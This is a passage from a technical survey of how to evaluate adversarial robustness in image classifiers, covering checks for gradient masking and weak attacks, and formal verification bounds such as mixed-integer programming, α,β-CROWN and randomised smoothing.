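The experimenter runs the same attack at a series of bounds ε, such as doubling from 2 to 128 brightness levels, and plots accuracy against ε. A larger bound allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so true robust accuracy cannot rise with ε. If accuracy under the attack rises, the attack at the larger bound has missed perturbations that it found at the smaller one.

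If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with ε = 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, because every pixel is within 0.5 of the mid-value. A deterministic network assigns that grey image to one class, which is right only for images from that class. With ten equally common classes, R is at most 10%, and any higher measured accuracy means the attack failed on some images. At ε = 1 the attacker can replace any image with one from another class, so R is zero unless the network assigns every image to the same class.

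Carlini and colleagues give a similar limit for Euclidean perturbations on MNIST. The median distance from a digit to the nearest image with a different label is less than 9, so a network that classifies both images correctly cannot be robust at that distance for more than half the digits.

The attack's step size has to grow with ε. If it stays fixed, the attack may be unable to cross the larger ranges, and the test would then wrongly indicate that the attack is failing even though it works well at the bound of interest.

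Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, applied several such tests to CIFAR-10 networks from eleven published defences and to simpler ones. Four of the networks show how the tests behave:

| Network | FGSM, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 | PGD, no bound | SPSA, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 35.0% | 29.5% | 8.0% | 0% | 39.0% | 27.5% |
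| Curvature regularisation | 40.5% | 35.5% | 8.0% | 0% | 48.0% | 33.5% |
| Feature scattering | 71.5% | 67.5% | 61.5% | 0% | 67.0% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 70.0% | 4.0% | 73.0% | 39.0% |

The last two rows are adversarial training methods whose accuracy is about 30 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. Adversarial interpolation fails the test, since 4% of images are still classified correctly under an attack with no bound. Feature scattering passes, although PGD at 8/255 misses adversarial examples for more than a quarter of the images. An attack can therefore succeed with unlimited perturbations and still miss many adversarial examples at the ε being evaluated.

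The slope of the curve is a better warning sign here. Doubling ε from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered PGD accuracy by only 6 points for feature scattering and 3.5 for adversarial interpolation. For the other nine published defences, it fell by 26 to 34 points. There is no theorem for how steep the curve must be, but a network whose accuracy hardly changes when ε doubles is suspicious. Differences of a few points may be chance, because the accuracies are all multiples of half a point, which probably means they come from 200 images. The SPSA accuracies are whole points, so they probably come from 100.

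### Attacks that should rank in a known order

PGD should break at least as many images as FGSM. If it breaks fewer, Carlini and colleagues suspect an error in the iterative attack and recommend plotting the loss at every step for a single image. A loss that jumps up and down suggests the step size is too large.

Catastrophic overfitting, where a network resists only the one-step attack used in its training, can cause the opposite pattern. Gomes trained a network with FGSM at ε = 16/255. Its accuracy was 71.0% on clean images, 77.0% under FGSM at 8/255 and 88.5% under FGSM at 16/255, so the attack made images easier to classify as the bound grew. Under PGD its accuracy was 0%. Gomes therefore treats a large difference between one-step and iterative attacks as a sign of masking, but some ordinary networks also show a large difference. One undefended network in the same tests had 43.0% accuracy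 under FGSM and 0% under PGD.

Comparing FGSM with PGD doesn't reveal a weak attack when both fail. The difference between them was 4 points for feature scattering and 2.5 for adversarial interpolation, where both failed, and 5 points for curvature regularisation, where PGD worked well.

Doubling the number of steps can be just as uninformative. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, added a module to a network that rescales its internal activations, together with two weighted penalties. Their CIFAR-10 results were:

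| Attack | Adversarial training | With the module | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-20 | 49.1% | 58.7% | 9.5 |
| PGD-100 | 47.5% | 57.0% | 9.5 |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 48.2% | 52.3% | 4.1 |
| AutoAttack | 44.3% | 47.3% | 3.0 |

Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered both networks' accuracies by about 1.6 points, so PGD seems equally close to convergence on both. But replacing PGD-100 with AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 3.2 points without the module and 9.7 points with it, which removes about two thirds of the module's apparent gain under PGD. Gonçalves and colleagues had avoided non-differentiable operations to reduce the risk of gradient masking, but PGD was evidently still less reliable on the network with the module.

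The comparison between gradient-based and query-based attacks is more useful, because the two can fail for different reasons. SPSA, short for simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, estimates the gradient from the network's outputs:

```
ĝ = v · [ ℓ(x + c·v) − ℓ(x − c·v) ] / (2c)
```

Each entry of v is +1 or −1 at random, and c is a small distance. SPSA averages this estimate over many random vectors v and then takes a step, as PGD does. Like Square Attack in the TRADES tests, it should do worse than PGD. If it does better, the network is probably masking its gradients, or the gradient attack has poor settings.

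This comparison works best image by image. Suppose PGD breaks 480 of 1,000 images and SPSA breaks 400. These totals show no problem with PGD, but if 60 of the images SPSA broke survived PGD, the true accuracy is at least six points below the PGD figure. Carlini and colleagues say there should be very few such images, and recommend looking for what those images have in common.

SPSA failed to expose the two masked networks in the table above. On the nine other published defences, its accuracies were 2.5 to 12.5 points higher than PGD's. On feature scattering and adversarial interpolation, they were half a point lower. Such a near-tie may itself be a warning, because a query-based attack with a modest budget should do clearly worse than PGD. With gradient clipping, a training method that limits the size of each parameter update, accuracy was 41.0% under SPSA and 11.5% under PGD, which is the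 normal order, yet AutoAttack reduced it to 0%.

Query-based attacks can miss adversarial examples for some of the same reasons as PGD. SPSA climbs the same kind of loss surface, so it can also get stuck in the many local maxima that hindered PGD on logit-squeezing networks. On a very confident network, the cross-entropy loss may round to zero at both x + c·v and x − c·v, which makes the gradient estimate zero. A margin loss avoids this. Carlini and colleagues warn that query-based attacks do poorly on randomised networks. They suggest adding an attack that uses only the predicted label, such as the boundary attack, because a defence has fewer ways to disrupt it by accident.

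An even simpler check is to try a few hundred thousand random perturbations on each of about a hundred images. If any of them fools the network on an image where PGD failed, the gradient attack needs improving. Finding none is only weak evidence that the attack is strong, because adversarial examples can occupy a tiny fraction of a space with thousands of dimensions.

### The first-order stationary condition

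Comparing attacks shows that one is failing but not where its search stopped. The first-order stationary condition measures, for a single image, how much further the attack could raise the loss if the loss were a straight-line function of the pixels from that point on. Let x be the original image, x_k the attack's final point and g the gradient of the loss at x_k. Then

```
c(x_k) = max over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of   (x′ − x_k)·g
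       = ε·‖g‖₁ − (x_k − x)·g
```

The second line follows because the best x′ moves every pixel to the edge of its range in the direction of the gradient's sign. Here ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

Suppose an attack with ε = 8 levels has changed the pixels of a three-pixel image by (8, −8, 3), and the gradient at the changed image is (0.02, −0.01, 0.005) per level. The first term is 8 × 0.035 = 0.28 and the second is 0.16 + 0.08 + 0.015 = 0.255, so c = 0.025. This all comes from the third pixel, which could still move 5 levels at a gain of 0.005 each. If the first pixel were at −8 instead of 8, c would be 0.345, because moving that pixel across the full range would gain another 0.32.

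At a true maximum c is zero, because every pixel with a nonzero gradient is already at the edge of its allowed range in the direction that increases the loss. A large c at the end of a run means the attack stopped early or is jumping back and forth. A pixel near black or white may not be able to move the full ε, so the code should calculate c using the range actually available, or c will never reach zero.

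For a concave loss, c would be an upper limit on how much more any attack could gain. But a network's loss usually isn't concave, and c is also zero at a poor local maximum or wherever the gradient vanishes. If the network's confidence shrinks the gradient in the example by a factor of a billion, c falls from 0.025 to 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹, although the third pixel is no closer to the edge. Dividing c by its largest possible value, 2ε‖g‖₁, is therefore better for a sweep. In the example, the ratio is 0.025 / 0.56, or about 4.5%, both before and after the gradient shrinks. If the average ratio rises with λ, the attack is ending further from convergence at large weights and needs more steps or a different step size there. The ratio is undefined where g is exactly zero, so the experimenter should count those images separately.

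### Six indicators of attack failure

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned several of these ideas into automatic tests. They describe six ways in which a gradient attack goes wrong, with an indicator and a remedy for each:

| Indicator | When it triggers | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient has zero length or its computation returns an error | Replace the faulty operation with a smooth one when computing gradients |
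| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by 10% or more on average very close to the image | Average over the network's randomness or over small input noise |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a different point | Keep the best point of the run |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps brought at least 1% of the total improvement | Change the step size or add steps |
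| Transfer failure | The result fools a simplified stand-in for the network but not the network itself | Attack the complete defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on ε | Change the loss |

The second and fourth indicators use these quantities:

```
V(x) = min( average of |L₀ − L_i| / L₀ over 100 random points,  1 )
D(x) = (fall in the best loss over the last 10 steps) / (fall over the whole run)
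```

L₀ is the loss at the image, and the L_i are the losses at points within a Euclidean distance of 0.001 of it. Pintor and colleagues define attacks as minimising a loss that favours a wrong class, so the loss falls as an attack progresses. If the best loss falls from 3.0 to 1.0 during a run, and 0.05 of that 2.0 fall comes in the last ten steps, then D, the last ten steps' share of the fall, is 2.5% and the indicator triggers.

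The choice of label in V matters when a penalty changes the size of the scores. If the loss uses the correct label, L₀ is close to zero for an image the model classifies correctly and confidently, and multiplying every score by ten makes V about ten times larger. A heavier penalty on the scores could then make V too small to signal a problem, even though the loss surface is no easier to attack. If the loss instead targets a wrong class, it is about equal to the margin for such an image, and V hardly depends on the scale of the scores.

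Pintor and colleagues found the silent-success fault in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries. They also point out that AutoAttack returns the original image when it finds no adversarial example. An experimenter who saves AutoAttack's output to reuse against other networks in the sweep would therefore save many unperturbed images.

The experimenter runs the tests in a fixed order, computing the first two indicators on a small random set of images and fixing any problem before starting the full attack. After the attack, the experimenter computes the third, fourth and fifth indicators and reruns the attack on the affected images. If accuracy is still high and no indicator has triggered, the last test removes the limit on ε for a few images. The protocol counts several of these failures as present if even one image triggers the indicator. For a sweep, the share of images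 that trigger it at each weight is more informative, because a rise from 1% to 40% would look like no change under the one-image rule.

If training with the penalty produces an ordinary network, the first and fifth indicators will rarely trigger. The others can also fail to trigger when an attack converges smoothly to a poor local maximum. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which catches known bugs but doesn't prove that a program has none.

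### Planting an adversarial example

All of these tests share a difficulty: when an attack fails on an image, nobody knows whether there was anything to find. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, removed the uncertainty in 2022 with a binarisation test. They alter the network so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then check whether the attack finds it. For each test image, the procedure is as follows:

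1. Draw 999 random points inside the allowed box around the image, and one point at a corner of the box.
2. Run all these points through every layer of the network except the last, and record the resulting features.
3. Train a new last layer with two outputs that separates the corner point from the image and the 999 inner points without error.
4. Rescale the new layer so that its scores cover about the same range as the original network's.
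5. Run the original attack on the new two-class network, starting from the image.

The corner point lies within ε of the image and gets the other label, so it is an adversarial example by construction. The test score is the share of images for which the attack finds this point or any other misclassified point within ε. Zimmermann and colleagues used 512 CIFAR-10 images for each defence and required a score of at least 0.95.

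The original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen published defences failed the test. Stronger attacks had already broken all thirteen defences or later did so. In one failed evaluation, the attack found an adversarial example for only 4% of the images because a coding error let the batch-normalisation statistics change during the attack. Freezing the statistics and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 gave a perfect test score and lowered the defence's accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

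Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In the first, the attack tried to change the network's predicted label instead of the true one, so on misclassified images it sometimes corrected the mistake. The test cannot detect this flaw because its two-class network always classifies the original image correctly. The second evaluated feature scattering, and the test with an unlimited ε also failed to detect that defence's masking. The planted problem was too easy for feature scattering, since random guessing solved more than 75% of the cases even after Zimmermann and colleagues raised the number of inner points to 9,999.

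The test therefore needs a random control. For each image, the experimenter tries 400 random points and records how often at least one succeeds. If the attack barely beats this rate, a high score is weak evidence that the attack works. Adding inner points or moving the decision boundary closer to the corner point makes the test harder. On one defence, as the boundary moved closer, the scores of PGD and APGD fell, while FAB's stayed at 1.0. The attacks ranked the same way on the real defence, where accuracy was 32.3% under PGD, 8.2% under APGD and 0.7% under FAB.

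Even a good attack may fail if the test problem is too hard, so Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack succeeds on nearly every image. The attack fails the test if no version gives a near-perfect score that is well above the random rate. Four of the thirteen stronger attacks also failed the test although they had broken the defences, so an attack can be good enough to refute a claim and still leave R uncertain.

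Passing the test is weaker evidence when the penalty acts on the class scores, because the test replaces the original last layer. An attack that fails because of how that layer combines the features may succeed on the replacement. Rescaling the scores preserves only part of the original problem. The features also change with λ, so the same settings may make the test harder at one weight than at another. An evaluation should therefore report the random rate alongside the test score at each weight.

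Compute is another constraint. All the results together took about 2,500 GPU-hours, or around 190 per defence. There might only be enough compute to run the full test at three or four weights in a sweep, and it makes sense to choose the two ends of the plateau and a point inside it.

### Combining signals automatically

Running every test by hand at every weight is laborious. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, describes open-source software that screens a network for gradient masking before starting expensive attacks. It computes three signals:

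- the average length of the loss gradient at the test images, with a warning above 0.1
- the discrepancy between attacks that use gradients and attacks that don't, with a warning above 0.15
- the gradient's sensitivity to small noise in the input, with a warning above 0.1.

The software flags a network if at least two of the three signals exceed their thresholds. Requiring two should reduce false alarms if the signals make different errors.

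Talluri calls the first signal the first-order stationary condition, but its formula includes neither the perturbation nor ε, so it doesn't measure whether an attack has converged. Gomes had earlier proposed the same average gradient length as a possible measure of masking, because a defended network with large gradients probably has an uneven loss surface. Masking by saturation, however, shortens gradients. A fixed threshold is also awkward in a sweep over the weight λ of a gradient penalty, because the penalty shortens gradients by design. The signal could weaken as λ rises even if masking was getting worse.

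The evidence comes from Talluri's own tests. In the main experiment, the software screened ten CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench and flagged two. In another, it detected 92% of twelve configurations known to mask gradients. That matches eleven of twelve, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 62% to 99.8%. A more serious problem is that Talluri chose the first signal's threshold to reach at least 92% on those same twelve configurations, so the result doesn't show how well the software would do on new ones.

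Removing one component at a time gave a rough idea of what each contributes. Detection fell to 67% without gradient length and to 83% without the comparison between attacks. However, the experiment did not directly test the three-signal rule as defined, because its third component was how well the network's features separate the classes, not the sensitivity to noise. The timings are also inconsistent. Talluri reports that screening is about 30 times faster than AutoAttack, but the times listed for the largest network, 14.9 seconds for screening and 5,420 for AutoAttack, imply a factor of more than 360.

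One of the two flagged networks, listed on RobustBench as Wong2020Fast, allows a partial outside check because Gomes had tested it four years earlier and seen no sign of masking. Its accuracy was 49.5% under PGD and 42.5% under AutoAttack, and this 7-point difference is within the range of 1 to 8 points for the other defences that seemed sound. Either the flag is a false alarm or Gomes's tests missed a mild case. Talluri acknowledges that the thresholds may need recalibration for other data and networks. Until someone independent has tested the thresholds on these, a flag is a good reason to attack a network harder, but it is too early to stop attacking a network just because it wasn't flagged.

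### The information bottleneck sweep

Information bottleneck models show what happens when someone applies several of these tests to a published sweep. The idea is to make a network compress its input, keeping only what it needs to predict the label. For each image x, the network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each of its internal features, draws the features z at random from that distribution, and classifies z. The training loss is

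```
average of  −log q(y | z)  +  β · KL( p(z | x) ‖ N(0, I) )
```

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second measures how far the feature distribution p(z | x) is from a standard normal distribution that is the same for every image. A larger β therefore limits how much information the features can carry about each image.

Alemi, Fischer and colleagues introduced this version in 2017 and reported that it made networks more robust, with the best results at β = 0.1. Fischer and Alemi later reported that a related model, the conditional entropy bottleneck, could beat adversarial training under PGD without losing clean accuracy. Neither objective includes perturbed images. It would be surprising if compression alone outperformed training on the attack itself, so such a result is a reason to check the attack.

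Korshunova, Stutz, Alemi and colleagues (2021) repeated the MNIST sweep in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*. They trained ten networks at each β with different seeds and attacked them with FGSM at ε = 0.2, 0.35 and 0.5. Adversarial accuracy was again much higher than for an ordinary network, but it peaked at β = 0.01 instead of 0.1. Clean accuracy stayed between 98.2% and 98.9% at every β, so it did not reveal a problem.

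The first warning was that some networks stayed above 10% accuracy at ε = 0.5. No network can truly do this, as the grey-image argument shows, so FGSM must have been missing adversarial examples. This result alone shows only that a one-step attack was too weak. Korshunova and colleagues therefore ran PGD on the β = 0.01 networks at ε = 0.2, with 40 steps of 0.01, just enough to cross the allowed range. As they added restarts, accuracy fell to zero. At ε = 0.1, with enough restarts, these networks proved less robust than the undefended baseline.

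If R is zero at β = 0.01 and ε = 0.2, the attack gap accounts for all of the FGSM accuracy at the best weight. The curve may peak at this weight only because FGSM worked worst there. Korshunova and colleagues reported the restart experiment only at this weight, so R is unmeasured at other values of β, though nothing suggests that it is high. If the network sampled new features on every pass, part of the fall in accuracy could also come from lucky draws.

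The CIFAR-10 results are harder to interpret. They come mainly from the conditional entropy bottleneck, whose weight is e^(−ρ), so a smaller ρ means heavier regularisation. The weight is 0.05 at ρ = 3, 0.14 at ρ = 2 and 0.37 at ρ = 1. Under 20-step PGD with a single start, some undefended networks scored higher than the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for adversarial training. These networks were the control, so the attack was too weak to measure the robustness of the bottleneck models.

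Korshunova and colleagues then combined two forms of APGD with an attack that targets each wrong class in turn. The undefended networks' accuracy fell to 0%. The bottleneck models varied widely between seeds, and the best of them, at ρ = 2, kept 15.8% accuracy. That is the highest score from several weights with ten seeds each, so it overstates what a typical run achieves. The results also exclude runs that collapsed to chance accuracy, mostly at ρ = 1. Excluding them is reasonable when asking whether a working network can be robust, but it hides how often heavy regularisation fails.

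The 15.8% is also only an upper bound on that network's R. The loss surface around its images looked flat, which hinders gradient attacks, and all three attacks in the combination use gradients. The obvious next test would be a gradient-free attack such as Square Attack, with repeated queries to average out the randomness. Korshunova and colleagues call their experiments inconclusive on whether bottleneck models improve on an undefended network. They could not explain the variation between seeds, but suggest that training difficulties and an attack that still fails on some networks may both contribute.

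They also looked for a reason to expect robustness in a toy problem with two features. The first feature predicts the label perfectly and ranges from −10 to 10, so an attacker usually has to move it a long way. The second predicts the label 90% of the time and ranges only from −1 to 1. An ideal bottleneck would need only the sign of the first feature, but the trained model relied on both, and shifting the second by 1 lowered the model's accuracy. So training did not reliably find the robust solution, even where compression ought to favour it.

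### Penalties that passed the tests

Curvature regularisation did much better. Its accuracy barely fell when Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave PGD more steps. That test alone proves little, as the example of Gonçalves and colleagues shows, but later tests supported its result. In the network that Gomes tested, SPSA left accuracy 12.5 points higher than PGD did, doubling ε lowered accuracy from 35.5% to 8.0%, and removing the bound lowered it to zero. AutoAttack took only 2 points off the PGD accuracy at 8/255, compared with 28.5 for feature scattering. The fall was also modest in Qin and colleagues' comparison. But all these results come from networks trained at a single chosen weight, so they don't show whether PGD stays reliable as the weight rises.

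Gomes did test three weights of another penalty, Jacobian regularisation, which limits how strongly the class scores respond to small changes in the pixels:

| Weight λ | Clean | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 77.5% | 4.5% | 18.0% | 4.0% |
| 0.5 | 71.0% | 9.0% | 19.0% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 63.5% | 13.0% | 22.0% | 10.0% |

SPSA is a weaker attack than PGD at every weight, and unbounded PGD reduced accuracy to 0% at all three. Accuracy under AutoAttack also rises with λ, though only to 10%. The difference between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy grows from 0.5 to 3 points, but with 200 images that would be a change from one image to six, too few to establish a trend. Accuracy is still rising at λ = 1, so finding where it levels off would take larger weights and a bigger test set.

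## Bounding robust accuracy from below

An attack tries a limited number of altered images, so its failure doesn't prove that the model classifies the rest correctly. With ε = 8 brightness levels, each of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 values, so there are up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ allowed images. Ten thousand restarts of 200 steps try two million of them. Using the gradient makes these far better choices than random images, but an untried image could still fool the model.

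A verification method reasons about the whole allowed set at once. If V is the share of test images that the method proves robust, then on the same images

```
V ≤ R ≤ A
```

The difference A − V is the share of images that neither the attack nor the verifier could settle.

### Exact verification

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) turns the search for an adversarial example into a mixed-integer program, a list of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each pixel becomes a variable confined to its allowed range. Most of the network translates directly because convolutions, average pooling and shortcut connections are already linear.

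A ReLU is not linear, because it turns its input s into h = max(s, 0). Suppose s always lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the unit always passes its input on, and if u is at most 0, it always outputs 0. Both kinds of unit are stable and need no special treatment. For an unstable unit, whose range includes both signs, the program adds a variable a that can only be 0 or 1:

```
h ≤ s − l·(1 − a)      h ≥ s
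h ≤ u·a                h ≥ 0
```

The constraints force h to equal 0 when a = 0 and s when a = 1. A final constraint requires some wrong class to score higher than the right one. The solver either finds values that satisfy every constraint, which give an adversarial example, or proves that no such values exist.

With k unstable units there are up to 2^k on-off patterns, so the method depends on keeping k small. Take a unit that computes 2p − q from two pixels with original values p = 0.5 and q = 0.2. At ε = 0.1 its input ranges from 0.5 to 1.1, so it is always on and therefore stable. At ε = 0.3 the range is −0.1 to 1.6, so the unit can be on or off and needs its own variable. Tjeng and colleagues compute these ranges by quick interval arithmetic and use a slower, tighter method only for units that are still undecided. In one MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, an average of 121 stayed unstable,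 and each image took an average of 3.5 seconds. When they replaced the separate lower and upper bounds on each unit's input with a single symmetric bound, the average time per image rose to 4,598 seconds.

Their largest network had 107,496 ReLUs and classified CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255. The solver reached its 1,200-second limit on only 0.31% of images, so R lies between 22.4% and 22.7%. However, the network had a clean accuracy of only 27%, and it came from certified training, which minimises a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss and so makes proofs easier.

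### Relaxation with branch and bound

The strongest current tools start with fast, pessimistic bounds and refine them only where necessary. α,β-CROWN, the best known of them, works roughly as follows:

1. Enclose each unstable ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line is h ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l), and the lower line is h ≥ αs, with a slope α between 0 and 1.
2. Carry these lines back through the layers to get a lower bound on the margin, the right class's score minus a wrong one's, that is linear in the pixels. Its minimum over the allowed box is easy to compute.
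3. Adjust the slopes by gradient ascent to raise that minimum. If it is positive for every wrong class, the image is robust.
4. Otherwise, pick an unstable ReLU and split the problem into s ≥ 0 and s ≤ 0. The ReLU is linear in each branch, and extra multipliers, the β in the name, carry the split into the bounds. Repeat until every branch has a positive bound, a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

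Suppose the margin is 0.2 + h − 0.5s, where h = max(0, s) and s is between −1 and 1. Its true minimum is 0.2. Replacing h with its lower bound αs gives a lower bound on the margin. With α = 0, that bound is 0.2 − 0.5s, which falls to −0.3 and so doesn't prove robustness. With α = 0.5, the bound is 0.2, which is enough to prove it. Splitting on the sign of s also works, since the margin is 0.2 + 0.5s when s ≥ 0 and 0.2 − 0.5s when s < 0, and neither falls below 0.2.

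Researchers compare such tools every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. In 2025, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, eight teams took part. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list thirteen tools. α,β-CROWN came first and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Its results on four sets of image classifiers were:

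| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Broken | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

These shares aren't verified accuracies, because the first three groups of problems exclude images that a basic verifier could already handle. Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is by far the largest network, but some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves few units unstable. The transformers are tiny and had to resist only ε = 1/255, but more than a third of their problems stayed open. All four sets date from 2022 to 2024, so they provide no evidence that the practical size limit rose between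 the last two competitions.

A proof is also only as reliable as the software that produced it. On a benchmark with hidden counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find, the organisers marked one of α,β-CROWN's 60 answers as incorrect. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but the designers of that benchmark had removed most images with known adversarial examples, so the competition had little chance of exposing a false proof. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while real networks use rounded arithmetic. An experimenter can catch some of these errors with little extra work by running the strongest attack on every image that the verifier reported as robust.

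### Attacks compared with the exact answer

When a verifier settles every image, R is known and so is the attack gap. Tjeng and colleagues achieved this for one small MNIST architecture, trained with the same certified method at four values of ε. The table gives their error rates as accuracies, with the best earlier lower bound in the last column:

| ε | PGD accuracy | Exact R | Attack gap | Earlier lower bound |
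|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.9% | 95.6% | 0.3 | 94.2% |
| 0.2 | 90.5% | 89.3% | 1.1 | 82.5% |
| 0.3 | 77.3% | 74.2% | 3.1 | 65.0% |
| 0.4 | 60.8% | 51.0% | 9.8 | 37.5% |

The attack gap grows from almost nothing to nearly 10 points, although nobody designed these networks to obstruct PGD. The lower bound also gets looser, going from 1.4 points below the true robust accuracy to 13.5 points below it. This sweep varies ε rather than a regularisation weight, but it shows that both errors can change steadily along a sweep. PGD missed mostly images whose nearest adversarial example lay close to the limit of ε, and a stronger attack might have found some of those examples.

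In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used exact verification to test whether adversarial training really works. They trained two MNIST networks with fewer than 100 hidden units each, one normally and one adversarially. For each of ten images and each of the nine wrong labels, they ran a strong gradient attack and then used the verifier Reluplex to search for the smallest change that produces that label. Reluplex determines whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance, so a binary search over distances finds the minimum.

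The verifier finished on both networks in 35 of the 90 cases. In these, adversarial training raised the average minimum change per pixel from 0.039 to 0.165 on a scale from 0 to 1, a factor of 4.2. The attack alone gave 0.042 and 0.18, almost the same ratio, because it overshot the true minimum by similar proportions on both networks. The average gain in these cases was therefore real, and no stronger attack could overturn it. In 7 of the 35 cases, though, adversarial training made the network easier to fool, by 12.8% on average. The evidence covers only ten images and one tiny network, and the cases that finished may not be typical of those that timed out.

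Exact methods can also expose much weaker attacks. In the competition's benchmark with hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN found 45, while SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that relies on PGD to find counterexamples, found none. The designers chose these problems to defeat PGD, so the result shows that PGD can fail badly but doesn't measure how often it does.

### The change between two weights

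Suppose R lies between 49% and 52% at one weight and between 50% and 53% at a larger one. Both limits rise by one point, which makes it tempting to conclude that R rose by one point as well. But the limits allow much more:

```
V₂ − A₁  ≤  R₂ − R₁  ≤  A₂ − V₁
50 − 52  ≤  R₂ − R₁  ≤  53 − 49
```

The change lies between −2 and +4 points. This interval is 6 points wide, the sum of the two separate widths, and sampling error widens it further.

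To confirm a plateau, the experimenter first chooses a tolerance t, the largest change that still counts as flat. The whole interval must then fit between −t and +t. If w₁ and w₂ are the widths and d is the difference between the midpoints, this requires

```
|d| + (w₁ + w₂)/2  ≤  t
```

For a tolerance of one point, the two intervals can average at most one point in width, even when their midpoints coincide. In the example above, the left side is 1 + 3 = 4, so the data can only support a plateau with a tolerance of at least 4 points. For a plateau over several weights, the condition must hold for every pair of weights.

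Ladner and colleagues describe six networks from certified training that show how hard such widths are to reach. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. If every image that it neither proved nor timed out on was misclassified or broken, the four CIFAR-10 networks have these intervals:

| ε | Network | V | Timed out | Upper limit on R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard width | 66.0% | 6.6% | 72.6% |
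| 2/255 | Wide | 60.3% | 14.3% | 74.6% |
| 8/255 | Standard width | 35.5% | 1.3% | 36.8% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 34.6% | 1.3% | 35.9% |

At 8/255, the change in R from widening the network is between −2.2 and +0.4 points, a range nearly narrow enough to be useful. At 2/255, the change could be anywhere from −12.3 to +8.6 points, even though the wide network's timed-out images alone took more than 16 days of computing. In a sweep, it makes sense to verify only the images that survive the attack, starting with the two ends of the apparent plateau.

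### Artefacts in the lower curve

A penalty can change how easy a network is to verify without changing how robust it is, so V may rise even if R does not. The competition's *Relusplitter* benchmark changes only the difficulty of verification. Its software rewrites a network to compute exactly the same function with more unstable ReLUs. R cannot change, but the proof becomes harder, so V may fall under a fixed time limit.

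Training has a similar effect. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks with the same architecture at ε = 0.1:

| Training | Unstable ReLUs | Time per image | V | Upper limit on R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 121 | 3.5 s | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| Adversarial | 546 | 136 s | 92.8% | 95.8% |

Judged by V alone, the adversarially trained network is almost three points worse. It may in fact be slightly better.

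Tjeng and colleagues suggest penalties that would make more ReLUs stable or more parameters zero, because both changes make verification easier. As an experimenter increased the weight of such a penalty, V could rise towards R while R stayed constant, and the rise could be mistaken for a gain in robustness. Mosbach and colleagues point out that lower bounds are usually too small to be useful unless training maximises them. Adding that goal may interfere with the defence under test, in which case the experimenter would be measuring a different defence.

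The effect of training on verification is also not always predictable. Reluplex finished 81 of 90 cases on the adversarially trained network but only 38 on the ordinary one. Carlini and colleagues checked whether fewer ReLUs switched between an image and its adversarial example in the adversarially trained network. They found no significant difference and did not explain why Reluplex finished more cases on it.

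The share of unresolved images helps to separate the two explanations. If V rises from 40% to 50% while A stays at 52%, the unresolved share falls from 12% to 2%, and R may have been 50% at both weights. But if V at the larger weight exceeds A at the smaller one, R must have risen, however hard either network was to verify.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing scales to large networks because it does not use their internal structure. It takes a trained classifier f and builds a new one, g, which adds Gaussian noise to the image many times and returns the class that f predicts most often. If f predicts that class with probability p above one half under noise of standard deviation σ, then no change to the image of Euclidean length below σ·Φ⁻¹(p) can alter g's output, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. In practice p is estimated from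 a finite sample, so the guarantee has a small chance of error.

The certificate applies to g, which may be robust where f is not. Suppose f is wrong on thin slices that contain 1% of the noisy images, and one slice passes next to the original image. An attacker can then fool f with a tiny change, but p is 0.99, so with σ = 0.25 the certificate for g extends to a distance of 0.58. The certified accuracy of g can therefore exceed the true robust accuracy of f, so it is not a valid lower end for an interval whose upper end is f's attack curve.

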